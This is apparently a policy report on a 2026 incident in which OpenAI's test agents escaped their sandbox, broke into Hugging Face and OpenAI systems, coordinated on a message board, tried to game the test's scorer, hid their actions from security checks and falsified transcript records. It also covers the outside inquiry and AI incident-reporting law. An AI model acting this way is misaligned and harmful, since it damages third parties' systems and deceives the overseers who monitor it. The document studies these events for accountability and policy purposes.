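Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not know about any of this until a week later. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. The agents' separate attack on OpenAI's own systems triggered the alert on 19 July. Staff investigating that attack found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI told Hugging Face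 on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and told the public on 21 July.

OpenAI was partly lucky to find out when it did. If the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone, the company would have had no alert on 19 July, and Hugging Face might have had to follow the server-name clue alone.

### Three researchers, six days and seven questions

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to a narrower inquiry than the one METR had just proposed. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research conducted the inquiry. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, which began on 29 July, 5 August and 15 August. OpenAI did not pay them but gave them free use of its models for the analysis.

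The investigators' main evidence was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and a copy of the message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR gave preliminary answers to all seven questions the two sides had agreed on.

| Question | METR's answer |
|---|---|
| Which models took part? | An internal research model (about 95% of the agents) and GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model (about 5%) |
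| What were their instructions? | ExploitGym tasks, with orders to use only the intended flaw |
| What did they do, and in what order? | Set up the main message board on 8 July, found credentials on 10 July and broke in on 11 July |
| How did they reason? | Most wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, and many recognised that the attack was out of bounds |
| Did they try to conceal their actions? | Yes, mainly from automated scoring and security checks |
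| Did they work together? | Yes. About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack |
| Did the test itself contribute? | Yes. Many tasks were impossible, which drove agents to look for ways to cheat |

OpenAI added the question about the test. Its figures support METR's answer. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. But OpenAI also chose to launch tens of thousands of agents at once, some with enough computing budget to run for days.

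METR found that most of the agents attacked Hugging Face in the hope of learning how to fool the scorer, whereas OpenAI's technical report describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. METR also found that, within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the hidden code for any task. They did not submit the codes because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. OpenAI was not checking how the agents got the codes, so they could have received full marks by submitting them.

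The evidence for this is good but not perfect. The researchers had an AI model label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' runs. Those figures are close, and the researchers did not have time to check the labels carefully. Stronger evidence is that the agents already had the codes, so they had little reason to steal them.

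Hardly any agents resisted. One recognised the attack as malicious and did not take part. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, although it had found the Hugging Face credentials itself. The researchers found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, also contained falsified records, in which an agent appeared to run one command but had actually run another. All the examples the researchers found were small tests, but the researchers could not rule out better forgeries, which would be harder to spot.

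### How the findings changed

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) lists five things she was wrong about when the inquiry began. For example, she had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately and that they wanted the answers to the test. Her views changed as OpenAI supplied more data.

OpenAI provided about 80 transcripts on the first visit and about 200 more later. Its staff had picked them by searching for signs of the intrusion. The full copy of the message board arrived only on the last day. In their first draft, the researchers wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions. They then proposed a broader set of data, but said they could proceed without it if they described what was missing. OpenAI chose to proceed without it because collecting everything would have taken much longer.

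During the second visit, the researchers measured how much they were missing by taking 100 random messages from the message board and looking for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the researchers could find the author of only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts it had selected covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

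For the third visit, OpenAI used a simple search to collect the transcript of every agent that appeared to have used the main message board. This produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which the researchers already had. The researchers sampled another 100 messages and traced 99 of them to agents in the enlarged set. If the agents in the set had written only 95% of the messages, a result this good would have come up less than 4% of the time. Some transcripts had gaps, so METR estimates that the researchers had a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

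The extra data affected the findings as well as the totals. According to Cotra, the researchers discovered on the second-to-last day of the inquiry that the agents had tried to manipulate their transcripts. An earlier search for deception had missed the falsified commands. If the inquiry had ended after the two days originally planned, the public would probably not have learned about the manipulation from METR.

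OpenAI deserves credit for inviting the researchers back, especially after they had shown how incomplete its first selection was. But they could show this only because they had the whole message board to sample. With the first 280 transcripts alone, they could not have calculated what share of the attack was missing.

### What OpenAI kept out of the inquiry

The period OpenAI set began on 26 June, but the researchers saw only one transcript from before 6 July. They agreed not to examine how training produced the agents' behaviour, whether the safeguards worked, how OpenAI ran its own investigation or whether its planned fixes would help. They also did not assess whether the breach was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

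The later attack on OpenAI's own systems was also out of scope, although it was serious. On 19 July agents gained administrator control of a group of OpenAI's machines. Metz and Stone of Bloomberg report that the agents read nearly 1,000 stored passwords and access keys and created connections that could have exposed some of OpenAI's systems to the internet.

OpenAI covered several of these subjects in its own report, not always to its advantage. It found that the research model had been rewarded in training for getting around obstacles in unintended ways, and that this behaviour had become more common during one of the training runs that produced it. OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

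The METR and Redwood researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check it. OpenAI says it engaged outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. But it had retained CrowdStrike to help its lawyers, so some of that work may be privileged.

The two reports appear to conflict on an important point. OpenAI writes that it observed attempts to manipulate records of agents' actions, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR found falsified commands in the transcripts OpenAI provided. OpenAI's statement comes from a discussion of training, so the reports may describe different runs or logs. An investigator with authority over both subjects could have asked OpenAI whether they do.

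OpenAI could also redact non-public information. The researchers' private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations in the public version, so the researchers paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model. In return, METR could tell readers whether the redactions mattered, and it stated that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

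OpenAI's influence went beyond redactions. The researchers revised the report's structure, emphasis and tone after the company's feedback, and they acknowledged that wanting developers to keep inviting outside investigators had affected their drafting. They might have made many of the same changes for any careful reader. The public cannot compare the drafts, so it has to take METR's word that the feedback did not change the report's conclusions.

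### Was it a good precedent?

METR says OpenAI set a "strong precedent" for future investigations. The company brought in outsiders while its own inquiry was ongoing, answered their questions and gave them the agents' unedited reasoning, which developers rarely share.

Some critics thought the scope was too narrow and the team too small. One asked why the inquiry had not covered the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own systems. A harsher objection is that an inquiry is not independent if the company under investigation can edit the report and decide whether the investigators may return.

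The criticism of the scope is the more useful of the two. The report contains plenty that OpenAI might have preferred to keep quiet, but nearly all of it concerns the agents, such as why one sacrificed its own chances to help the others. None of the seven questions is about what OpenAI's managers and engineers knew or decided, and the report doesn't explain why the on-call staff let the test continue in June.

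OpenAI's own report does little to fill that gap. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a LessWrong commentary, criticizes the report for including essentially none of the models' reasoning in their own words and none of the employees' reasoning. Forlini writes that OpenAI also left out the exact prompt it gave the agents, and that Hugging Face's account of the attack was more technical.

METR and its critics are partly judging the inquiry by different standards. It was much more open than is usual for AI companies, but much more restricted than an air crash investigation.

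### What a subpoena would have changed

Legal powers would have removed only some of the inquiry's limits. The comparison below assumes an official body with authority over AI incidents and powers similar to the NTSB's.

| Limit | Would legal powers have removed it? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI set the dates and had to agree to the questions | Yes |
| The inquiry did not cover staff decisions | Mostly, apart from privileged advice and answers that might incriminate someone |
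| OpenAI could redact the report | Mostly, although officials would still protect some trade secrets |
| The researchers needed to preserve good relations | Mostly |
| Nobody could run the main model | Perhaps |
| OpenAI selected the transcripts | Partly |
| Some records were missing or false | No |
| There was too much text for people to read | No |
| The researchers relied on AI analysis | No |

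A legal power to investigate would have helped most in tracing the warnings. Officials could have started in May, read staff messages from the day of the June alert and questioned the people who decided not to stop the test. They could also have looked for the agents' older messages. OpenAI told METR that rebuilding the package store on 6 July had erased the messages from it, but OpenAI also writes that its staff preserved the old store's data the day before. Officials could have used a legal demand to find out whether the messages from May and June survive in that copy.

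A power to demand documents might not have let investigators test the research model. OpenAI told the researchers that it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that even its own staff could not use it. The model still exists, so a power to conduct tests might cover it. Investigators would then need to run it in a far more secure environment than the one its agents had escaped from, which would probably mean working with OpenAI's engineers.

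The power to compel disclosure would also have only partly solved the problem of selection. Officials could have demanded all the transcripts from the tens of thousands of agents, but most of those agents never used the message board. If they had asked only for transcripts that mentioned Hugging Face, they might have received much the same incomplete set that METR did at first. The successful search depended on knowing how the agents had communicated. The Florida police had a similar problem after the Key Largo crash, when they relied on Tesla to tell them which data to request.

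Unlike METR, an official could have penalized a false answer. OpenAI assured the researchers that their transcripts were unredacted, and they saw no sign otherwise. A legal duty to answer truthfully would have made that assurance more reliable, but it could not have protected against an honest mistake about which records existed.

A subpoena also could not have recovered information missing from the records. The transcripts did not show when each action took place, so the researchers had to estimate the times. Records of some activity disappeared when the agents' machines reset. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained control of the machines that ran it. The researchers thought it unlikely that agents had changed the messages, but could not rule it out.

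A government would have faced the same volume of text. Semafor estimated it at the equivalent of 10,000 novels, which would take twenty people about two years to read if each finished one novel's worth every working day. Officials could have taken longer than six days and hired more people, but they would still have needed AI to find the important passages.

The AI agents that analysed the evidence for METR wrote well over a thousand pages, too much for the researchers to check in full. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a graph, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Most of the analysis came from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The researchers did not catch it lying, but METR was not confident that they would have noticed if it had. An official body could reduce this risk by using another developer's model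 as a check, but it would still need people to compare the results with the original transcripts.

Legal powers might also have slowed the inquiry. METR published its report 36 days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, quickly enough for other developers to check their own systems for similar message boards. If OpenAI had challenged a subpoena in court, the first hearing might not have taken place within that time. Officials could avoid some of the delay by letting a voluntary inquiry go ahead while they pursued the evidence it did not cover, provided the company preserved all of the evidence.

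## What the law requires now, and what is proposed

OpenAI told the European Union's AI Office about the Hugging Face breach. In California, where OpenAI is based, officials said state law did not require the company to report it. Both outcomes depend on a few words in each law's definition of an incident.

### Four reporting laws

Three American states have passed reporting laws for frontier developers, beginning with California's SB 53. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, then signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, five days before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

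All three laws apply to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and place extra duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model is a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. Companies can sign an EU code of practice to show that they comply with the Act, and OpenAI has signed it.

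| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act (models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | The same four | The same four | A "serious incident" |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours | "Without undue delay"; the code sets 2 to 15 days |
| Content | Date, why it qualifies, short description, any internal use | The same | Nearly the same | "Relevant information" and possible fixes; the code adds a root-cause analysis |
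| Near misses | Only some deception by a model | The same | The same | Unclear |
| Internal models | Yes, above the computing threshold | Yes, above the threshold | Yes, above the threshold | Uncertain |
| Preservation of incident evidence | No specific duty | No specific duty | No specific duty | The code requires five years for incident documentation |
| Power to investigate | None specific to incidents | An office monitors compliance and makes rules | Outside audits from 2028 | Documents, information and access to the model |
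| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from 2028 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires "a short and plain statement" of what happened and makes later corrections optional, so a company could fill in the state's form in one paragraph. The federal order under which officials penalised Cruise required a full description of the crash. An AI company that left out a fact as important as the one Cruise omitted would therefore have more room to argue that it had complied with California's law.

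The deadlines are less important than they look. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible for the breach, and it told the public the next day. If the breach had qualified, OpenAI would have had until 23 July to report it under New York's rule and until 4 August under California's. A duty to report would have made more difference in cases like the RubyGems attack, where OpenAI said nothing until outsiders traced the attack.

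The only information SB 53 requires companies to keep for five years is the text they redact from documents they publish. Incident transcripts are not among those documents unless a company chooses to publish them.

Illinois comes closest to an outside check. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year and give it all the materials it reasonably needs. Developers may require the auditor to work on their premises and forbid it to copy anything. The audit covers the part of the act on safety frameworks and transparency, while the duty to report incidents is in a separate part. An auditor could still come across unreported incidents, because each developer's framework must explain how the developer identifies and responds to incidents.

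The American fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company with more than $500 million in revenue. Under the EU Act, a company with €20 billion in worldwide turnover could be fined up to €600 million.

California and Illinois also protect some employees who report dangers. California's SB 53 covers only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer with other duties who noticed an escaped agent might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

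### The breach under California law

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which receives SB 53 reports, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported the remark. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out without authorisation, and this results in death or injury.
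2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

OpenAI clearly lost control of its agents, but nobody was hurt, which rules out the first and third kinds. The second comes closer, because SB 53 defines catastrophic risk partly by what the model does. Its examples include carrying out a cyberattack without supervision and evading the developer's control, and both happened in the Hugging Face breach. But the definition covers only risks that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property losses. Nothing known about the breach suggests damage on that scale.

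The fourth kind requires no injury, so it offers the best argument that OpenAI had to report. SB 53 excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", but ExploitGym tested whether models could hack software, not whether they would deceive OpenAI. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exclusion more broadly, stating that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The exclusion does not apply to the other three kinds of incident.

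Snow gave the state's view 16 days before METR published the strongest evidence of deception, its finding that some agents had falsified their transcripts. That evidence might not have changed the state's view. OpenAI maintains that the attempts at manipulation it observed did not affect the logs its monitors use, and "materially increased catastrophic risk" is a matter of judgement, so lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the breach qualified.

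It is also unclear whether the main model was a "frontier model". LawAI points out that no public data shows whether the model's training used more than 10²⁶ operations. As training methods become more efficient, developers will be able to build more dangerous models below that threshold.

New York and Illinois copied California's four definitions, so a similar breach in 2027 would probably fall below the threshold in all three states. A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a fair description of the law, but the breach was far from routine.

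Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered it. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have required annual outside audits.

California still had ways to investigate. SB 53 forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers can face a penalty for breaking their own published safety frameworks. The state attorney general also has general investigative powers, and has since subpoenaed OpenAI. But if officials receive no report of an incident, they must hear about it from someone else before they can investigate. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was "actually complying with SB 53".

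### The breach under EU law

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. LawAI explains that legislators wrote the definition of a serious incident for AI systems, meaning models set up for particular uses. They added rules for the models themselves after ChatGPT appeared, but did not adapt the definition. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these results:

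- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Read literally, the Act may not have required a report. Nobody died, Hugging Face does not count as critical infrastructure in EU law, and LawAI sees no public evidence of a sufficiently serious rights violation. The remaining ground for reporting is harm to property, but in the context of AI systems "property" appears to mean physical objects, and the agents did not damage any.

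California's law defines property as "tangible or intangible", so stolen data could count, but only towards a $1 billion threshold.

The European Commission, which alone enforces the EU's rules for these models, reads the duty more broadly. Its guidelines extend it to "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure", and give the "(self-)exfiltration" of a model's parameters as an example. In self-exfiltration, the model copies itself out of a secure environment. LawAI infers that the guidelines cover attacks by a model as well as attacks on one. The code of practice also requires a report when a model's involvement leads to a serious cybersecurity breach, and sets a five-day deadline.

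LawAI argues for this reading from the purpose of the duty, since the AI Office cannot supervise risks it never hears about. EU courts consider a law's purpose and context along with its wording. But neither the guidelines nor the code binds the courts, and a company contesting a fine could argue that legislators listed four kinds of harm and the Commission added a fifth.

It is also unclear whether the Act covers the models involved. It applies to models on the EU market, and OpenAI says it did not intend to release the internal model that most of the agents ran on. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, two days before the break-in. Because the Act covers indirect causes, Sol's smaller role was probably enough to require OpenAI to report the incident, and a useful report would then have to describe the internal model too. If all the agents had used the internal model,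 OpenAI would have had a much stronger argument for not reporting.

OpenAI did not report the RubyGems attack to the AI Office, and has not said whether it reported the breach of Australia's Medicare portal. LawAI suggests that the legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. It wants the AI Office to confirm that attacks by models count as reportable incidents, and to include near misses that reveal a material increase in risk.

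### The AI Office's powers

The EU has stronger powers over an incident than any of the three states under their AI laws. Under Article 91, the Commission, which includes the AI Office, can demand the documents that developers must keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. Article 92 lets the Office test a model when those documents are insufficient or when it is investigating a systemic risk. The Office can ask for access to the source code and appoint independent experts. If the Commission finds a serious problem, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

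Article 101 makes the other powers much more useful by allowing fines for refusing a request for information, giving a misleading answer or denying access to the model.

These articles give no power to compel testimony, so an engineer could decline to explain who let the test continue in June. The powers also apply only to models the Act covers. The AI Office could probably have tested Sol, but OpenAI could have disputed the Office's right to test the internal model.

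The reporting duty began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers over these models began only a year later. When agents attacked RubyGems in May 2026, the Commission could not yet fine a developer for failing to report.

Article 73 separately covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Providers must report serious incidents to national authorities, usually within 15 days, but within 10 days after a death and two days after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. They must also investigate the incident. Before informing the authorities, they may not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. This restriction resembles the US rule against moving aircraft wreckage, and the Act has no equivalent for frontier models.

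The high-risk rules were due to apply mainly from August 2026. An amendment in force since 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery, as the National Law Review reported that month. Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so in practice it will produce few reports before those dates. The delay does not affect the AI Office's powers over frontier models.

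### Federal rules and voluntary promises

The United States has no general federal law that requires AI companies to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models. CNA reported in September that several older laws could apply, depending on the harm:

- Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors.
- Every state requires companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal information.
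- The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads consumers about safety.
- The Justice Department can use existing laws on fraud and computer crime.

Each law leaves a gap for AI agents. The investor rule concerns attacks on a company's own systems and information, so it fits Hugging Face's position better than OpenAI's. Whether notification laws apply depends on whose data a breach exposed, and criminal liability usually depends on what people intended. LawAI believes prosecutors have a plausible case under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, but says courts would first have to settle difficult questions about intent and corporate responsibility. LawAI wants Congress to make the law explicitly cover developers who recklessly cause break-ins.

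The Trump administration has relied mainly on public pressure and voluntary agreements. In October, for example, the White House task force demanded immediate disclosure of incidents but announced no penalty for not complying.

AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on 29 September. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month after that deadline, so the auditors may start work before they know what to measure the companies against. An auditor with broad access could find incidents that a company had missed. But if a company limited that access, the government could not force it to open its records under the accord, because the accord is voluntary.

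A June executive order took the same approach to pre-release testing. It asks developers to give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners, and it rules out mandatory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. In November, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill to make such reviews mandatory. A review could show that a model is good at hacking, but officials would still need another way to learn that it had already broken into a computer system.

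Six countries and ten companies signed the main international promise, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on 9 November. France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among them, but the United States, China, Google and Meta were not, The Next Web reported. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadline. OpenAI discovered a breach in August and did not tell Australia about it until 10 September, and the Paris Call would not clearly rule out a similar delay.

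### What the bills in Congress would add

Most of the pending federal proposals would create a reporting duty, an investigator or a regulator.

| Proposal | Main powers it would add | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act | An independent board with subpoenas | Introduced in the Senate |
| ROOT CAUSE Act | A review board inside the cybersecurity agency CISA | Introduced in the House on 18 November |
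| AI Kill Switch Act | Incident reports within 15 days and shutdown orders | In a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act | A federal AI regulator, under a revised version | Introduced in the House; revision proposed in November |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before a powerful model's release | Proposed; not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Discussion draft |

Of the proposals, Senator Ed Markey's board would be the most like the NTSB. The president would appoint its five members and the Senate would confirm them, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*. ExecutiveGov reports that the board could subpoena evidence and would have to publish its findings, but would not regulate companies. It could investigate major cyber incidents on federal civilian systems and other systems, particularly those supporting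 critical infrastructure. The Hugging Face breach might qualify, but the false tip to the Philadelphia police probably would not, because the agent only filled in a public form.

The ROOT CAUSE Act, from Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, is more cautious. Its board would look for the causes of major incidents without assigning liability, and would have no power to regulate or enforce rules. The board could open an investigation only by majority vote, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the bill includes rules on access to information, but neither outlet mentions subpoena power. Without that power, the board would depend on companies' cooperation, as the Cyber Safety Review Board did.

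Other bills, including Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, focus on requiring companies to report incidents. CNA describes, without naming it, a bill that would require them to report a model's attempts to evade human oversight, even before those attempts caused harm. Officials would then learn about more near misses, but they would need a separate power to check the companies' reports.

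Moran also sponsors the AI Kill Switch Act with Representative Ted Lieu. They introduced it two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the breach, but it might not have covered that incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and applies only to systems that companies offer to others. OpenAI's agents began their escape during a structured test, and most of them used an unreleased model. Many of the other incidents that companies disclosed in 2026 also began in tests, so the exclusion would leave out much of what officials most need to hear about.

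The FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft released in June. According to Lau and colleagues, the draft would have required the largest developers to undergo audits twice a year and report critical incidents to federal regulators, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. The bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan then introduced would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in several areas, including incident reporting. In November, Trahan proposed a revision that would let stronger state laws stand.

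*The strongest AI bills yet*, published in the newsletter Transformer in December, compares the FRONTIER revision with the SAFE AI Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The FRONTIER revision sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would go further than the others by putting government evaluators inside AI companies and making developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. Evaluators working at OpenAI might have heard about the agents' message board in May or June without waiting for a report. But most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

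Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress but have not agreed on how to handle AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispute over whether to create a special House panel on AI. Some incoming committee leaders oppose the panel because it could take over part of their work.

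### Rewriting California's law

California may act sooner. Executive Order N-9-26 directs state agencies to recommend changes to existing law, including a new definition of critical safety incidents that covers breaches like the one at Hugging Face. LawAI has proposed detailed amendments in response.

Its first priority is to base reporting on observable events rather than judgement. Developers would have to report an autonomous cyberattack by a model, or a model's escape from its developer's controls, even if it did no harm. The duty would apply to all of a frontier developer's foundation models, including unreleased ones and those below the computing threshold. Developers would also report near misses and anything else they considered important to public safety or national security.

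Under this definition, OpenAI might have had to report before the attack. Its agents reached the internet on 26 May, and a team at the company noticed around then. Under California's current 15-day deadline, a report would have been due by about 10 June, a month before the break-in. Cal OES could then have asked what OpenAI was doing about the package store. This assumes that the team would have recognised the escape as reportable and told the company's lawyers, but warnings were not passed on well inside OpenAI that summer.

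LawAI would also give Cal OES the powers of an investigator. The agency could:

- compel records and testimony
- order a developer to investigate particular questions
- examine the systems involved, with help from outside experts
- publish what it found

Developers would have to preserve evidence of an incident for five years. That would cover the delays in all the 2026 cases, including the visa forms, if the developer recognised the incident before deleting its records. LawAI would pair its broader definition of an incident with a duty to maintain reasonable detection procedures, so that companies could not avoid reporting by not looking for incidents.

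LawAI's amendments would also replace SB 53's weak reporting rule for internal use of models. Large developers already send Cal OES summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models. A company can therefore reduce what the state learns by assessing those risks less thoroughly. The amendments would require a quarterly report on each category of catastrophic risk, with an update within 24 hours if a risk rose substantially.

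Cal OES could add new kinds of reportable incident by regulation. New York's financial regulator already has broad authority to make rules under the RAISE Act, which might let it ask for more detail in reports. It probably could not use that authority to remove the requirement for death or injury, because the legislature wrote it into the act.

### Costs, secrecy and political misuse

Broader laws would cost more because companies would need people to search for incidents and write reports. A state that received hundreds of minor reports could also miss the serious ones. *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, praises SB 53 for "building rules around demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms". That argument for the present thresholds has been weaker since July 2026, because AI agents have now demonstrated that they can break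 into outside companies. Lawmakers could add such break-ins to the law without trying to regulate every speculative danger. New York and Illinois charge the largest developers for the cost of administering their laws, so taxpayers and small companies don't have to pay it.

Companies have good reasons to keep some details secret. A report might describe a flaw that other people could exploit, or reveal how an unreleased model works. California therefore exempts incident reports from public-records requests and will publish only an anonymised annual summary.

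But this secrecy limits what anyone else can learn. Anthropic searched its own test runs because OpenAI had announced its breach publicly, and a confidential report to Cal OES would not have prompted that search. SB 53 lets the state pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but does not provide for sharing them with other developers. LawAI's proposal would allow confidential alerts to companies with the same weakness, and anonymised findings for the public. The alerts would warn companies quickly without publishing the flaw, though outsiders would still have to trust the state's account of the incident.

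Duplication is a problem partly because there is no federal law. If the states adopted broader definitions separately, one break-in could require reports to California, New York, Illinois and the European Union, with different deadlines. The three states' forms require nearly the same facts, so the paperwork would be modest. All three state laws let a company follow an equivalent federal reporting standard if the state approves one, although Illinois would accept only a standard that includes independent audits.

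Congress could replace the state laws with one national duty, but companies would gain most from a national law weaker than the states' rules. The administration may also try to remove the state laws before Congress acts. Davis Wright Tremaine warns that California's and New York's laws could be "prime targets" under an executive order that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws.

Repeated investigations could be more burdensome than repeated reports. OpenAI has faced inquiries from at least two state attorneys general and from members of Congress over the same events. A federal board could reduce that burden if it had first claim on the evidence, as the NTSB normally does after a crash. Without that priority, a new board would add to the inquiries OpenAI has to answer.

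The risk of political misuse is harder to dismiss. After the November elections, Markey, who sponsored the bill for an investigation board, wrote that Congress would need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas we'll be printing". He was replying to someone who wanted televised trials of technology executives. The present administration has also given companies reason for concern. In March the Defense Department removed Anthropic from its supply chain after a dispute over how the military could use Claude. LawAI recounts that a federal judge in California found that the government had retaliated against the company for criticising it, although an appeals court in Washington upheld the removal under a different law.

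The two board proposals offer some protection. Neither board could fine a company, and the ROOT CAUSE Act would require published criteria for choosing cases as well as a majority vote. But a majority could vote against investigating a company that the president favoured, and Senate confirmation does little to make Markey's board independent if a president can dismiss its members at will. Congress could remove some of this discretion by requiring an inquiry whenever an AI agent breaks into an outsider's system and causes harm above a set level, whether the company involved supports or criticises the administration.

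## When the harm cannot be reversed

Reporting laws and investigation boards mostly start work after an incident, which is a serious weakness if nobody can undo the harm. The argument has three premises:

1. People learn from an incident by preventing the next one like it, so this works for harms that recur and that society can survive.
2. Some harms that AI could cause are permanent, or too large for society to let them happen twice.
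3. A report or inquiry after such a harm comes too late for its victims.

If all three are true, society needs protection that works before the first such harm. The third is hard to dispute. The second is already true of individual deaths, but for larger harms it is a forecast. The first leaves out near misses, which people can learn from without anyone being hurt. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether near misses would give enough warning.

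### Final for a person or final for society

People can learn from a death even though it cannot be reversed. Data recovered from the Tesla in the Key Largo crash that killed Naibel Benavides Leon could help engineers prevent similar crashes. The aviation industry can change its procedures even after its worst accidents, such as the 1977 collision of two aircraft at Tenerife, which killed 583 people (Ortega, 2025, *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats*).

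Other harms would also be irreversible for society. Anthrax leaked from a Soviet laboratory in 1979 and killed 68 people within six weeks, but the outbreak ended because anthrax rarely passes from person to person. Ortega cites an estimate that a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic could kill tens of millions of people if it escaped from a laboratory. Some experts fear that AI could help people make such a pathogen. Even if investigators identified the source within a month, the disease could keep spreading.

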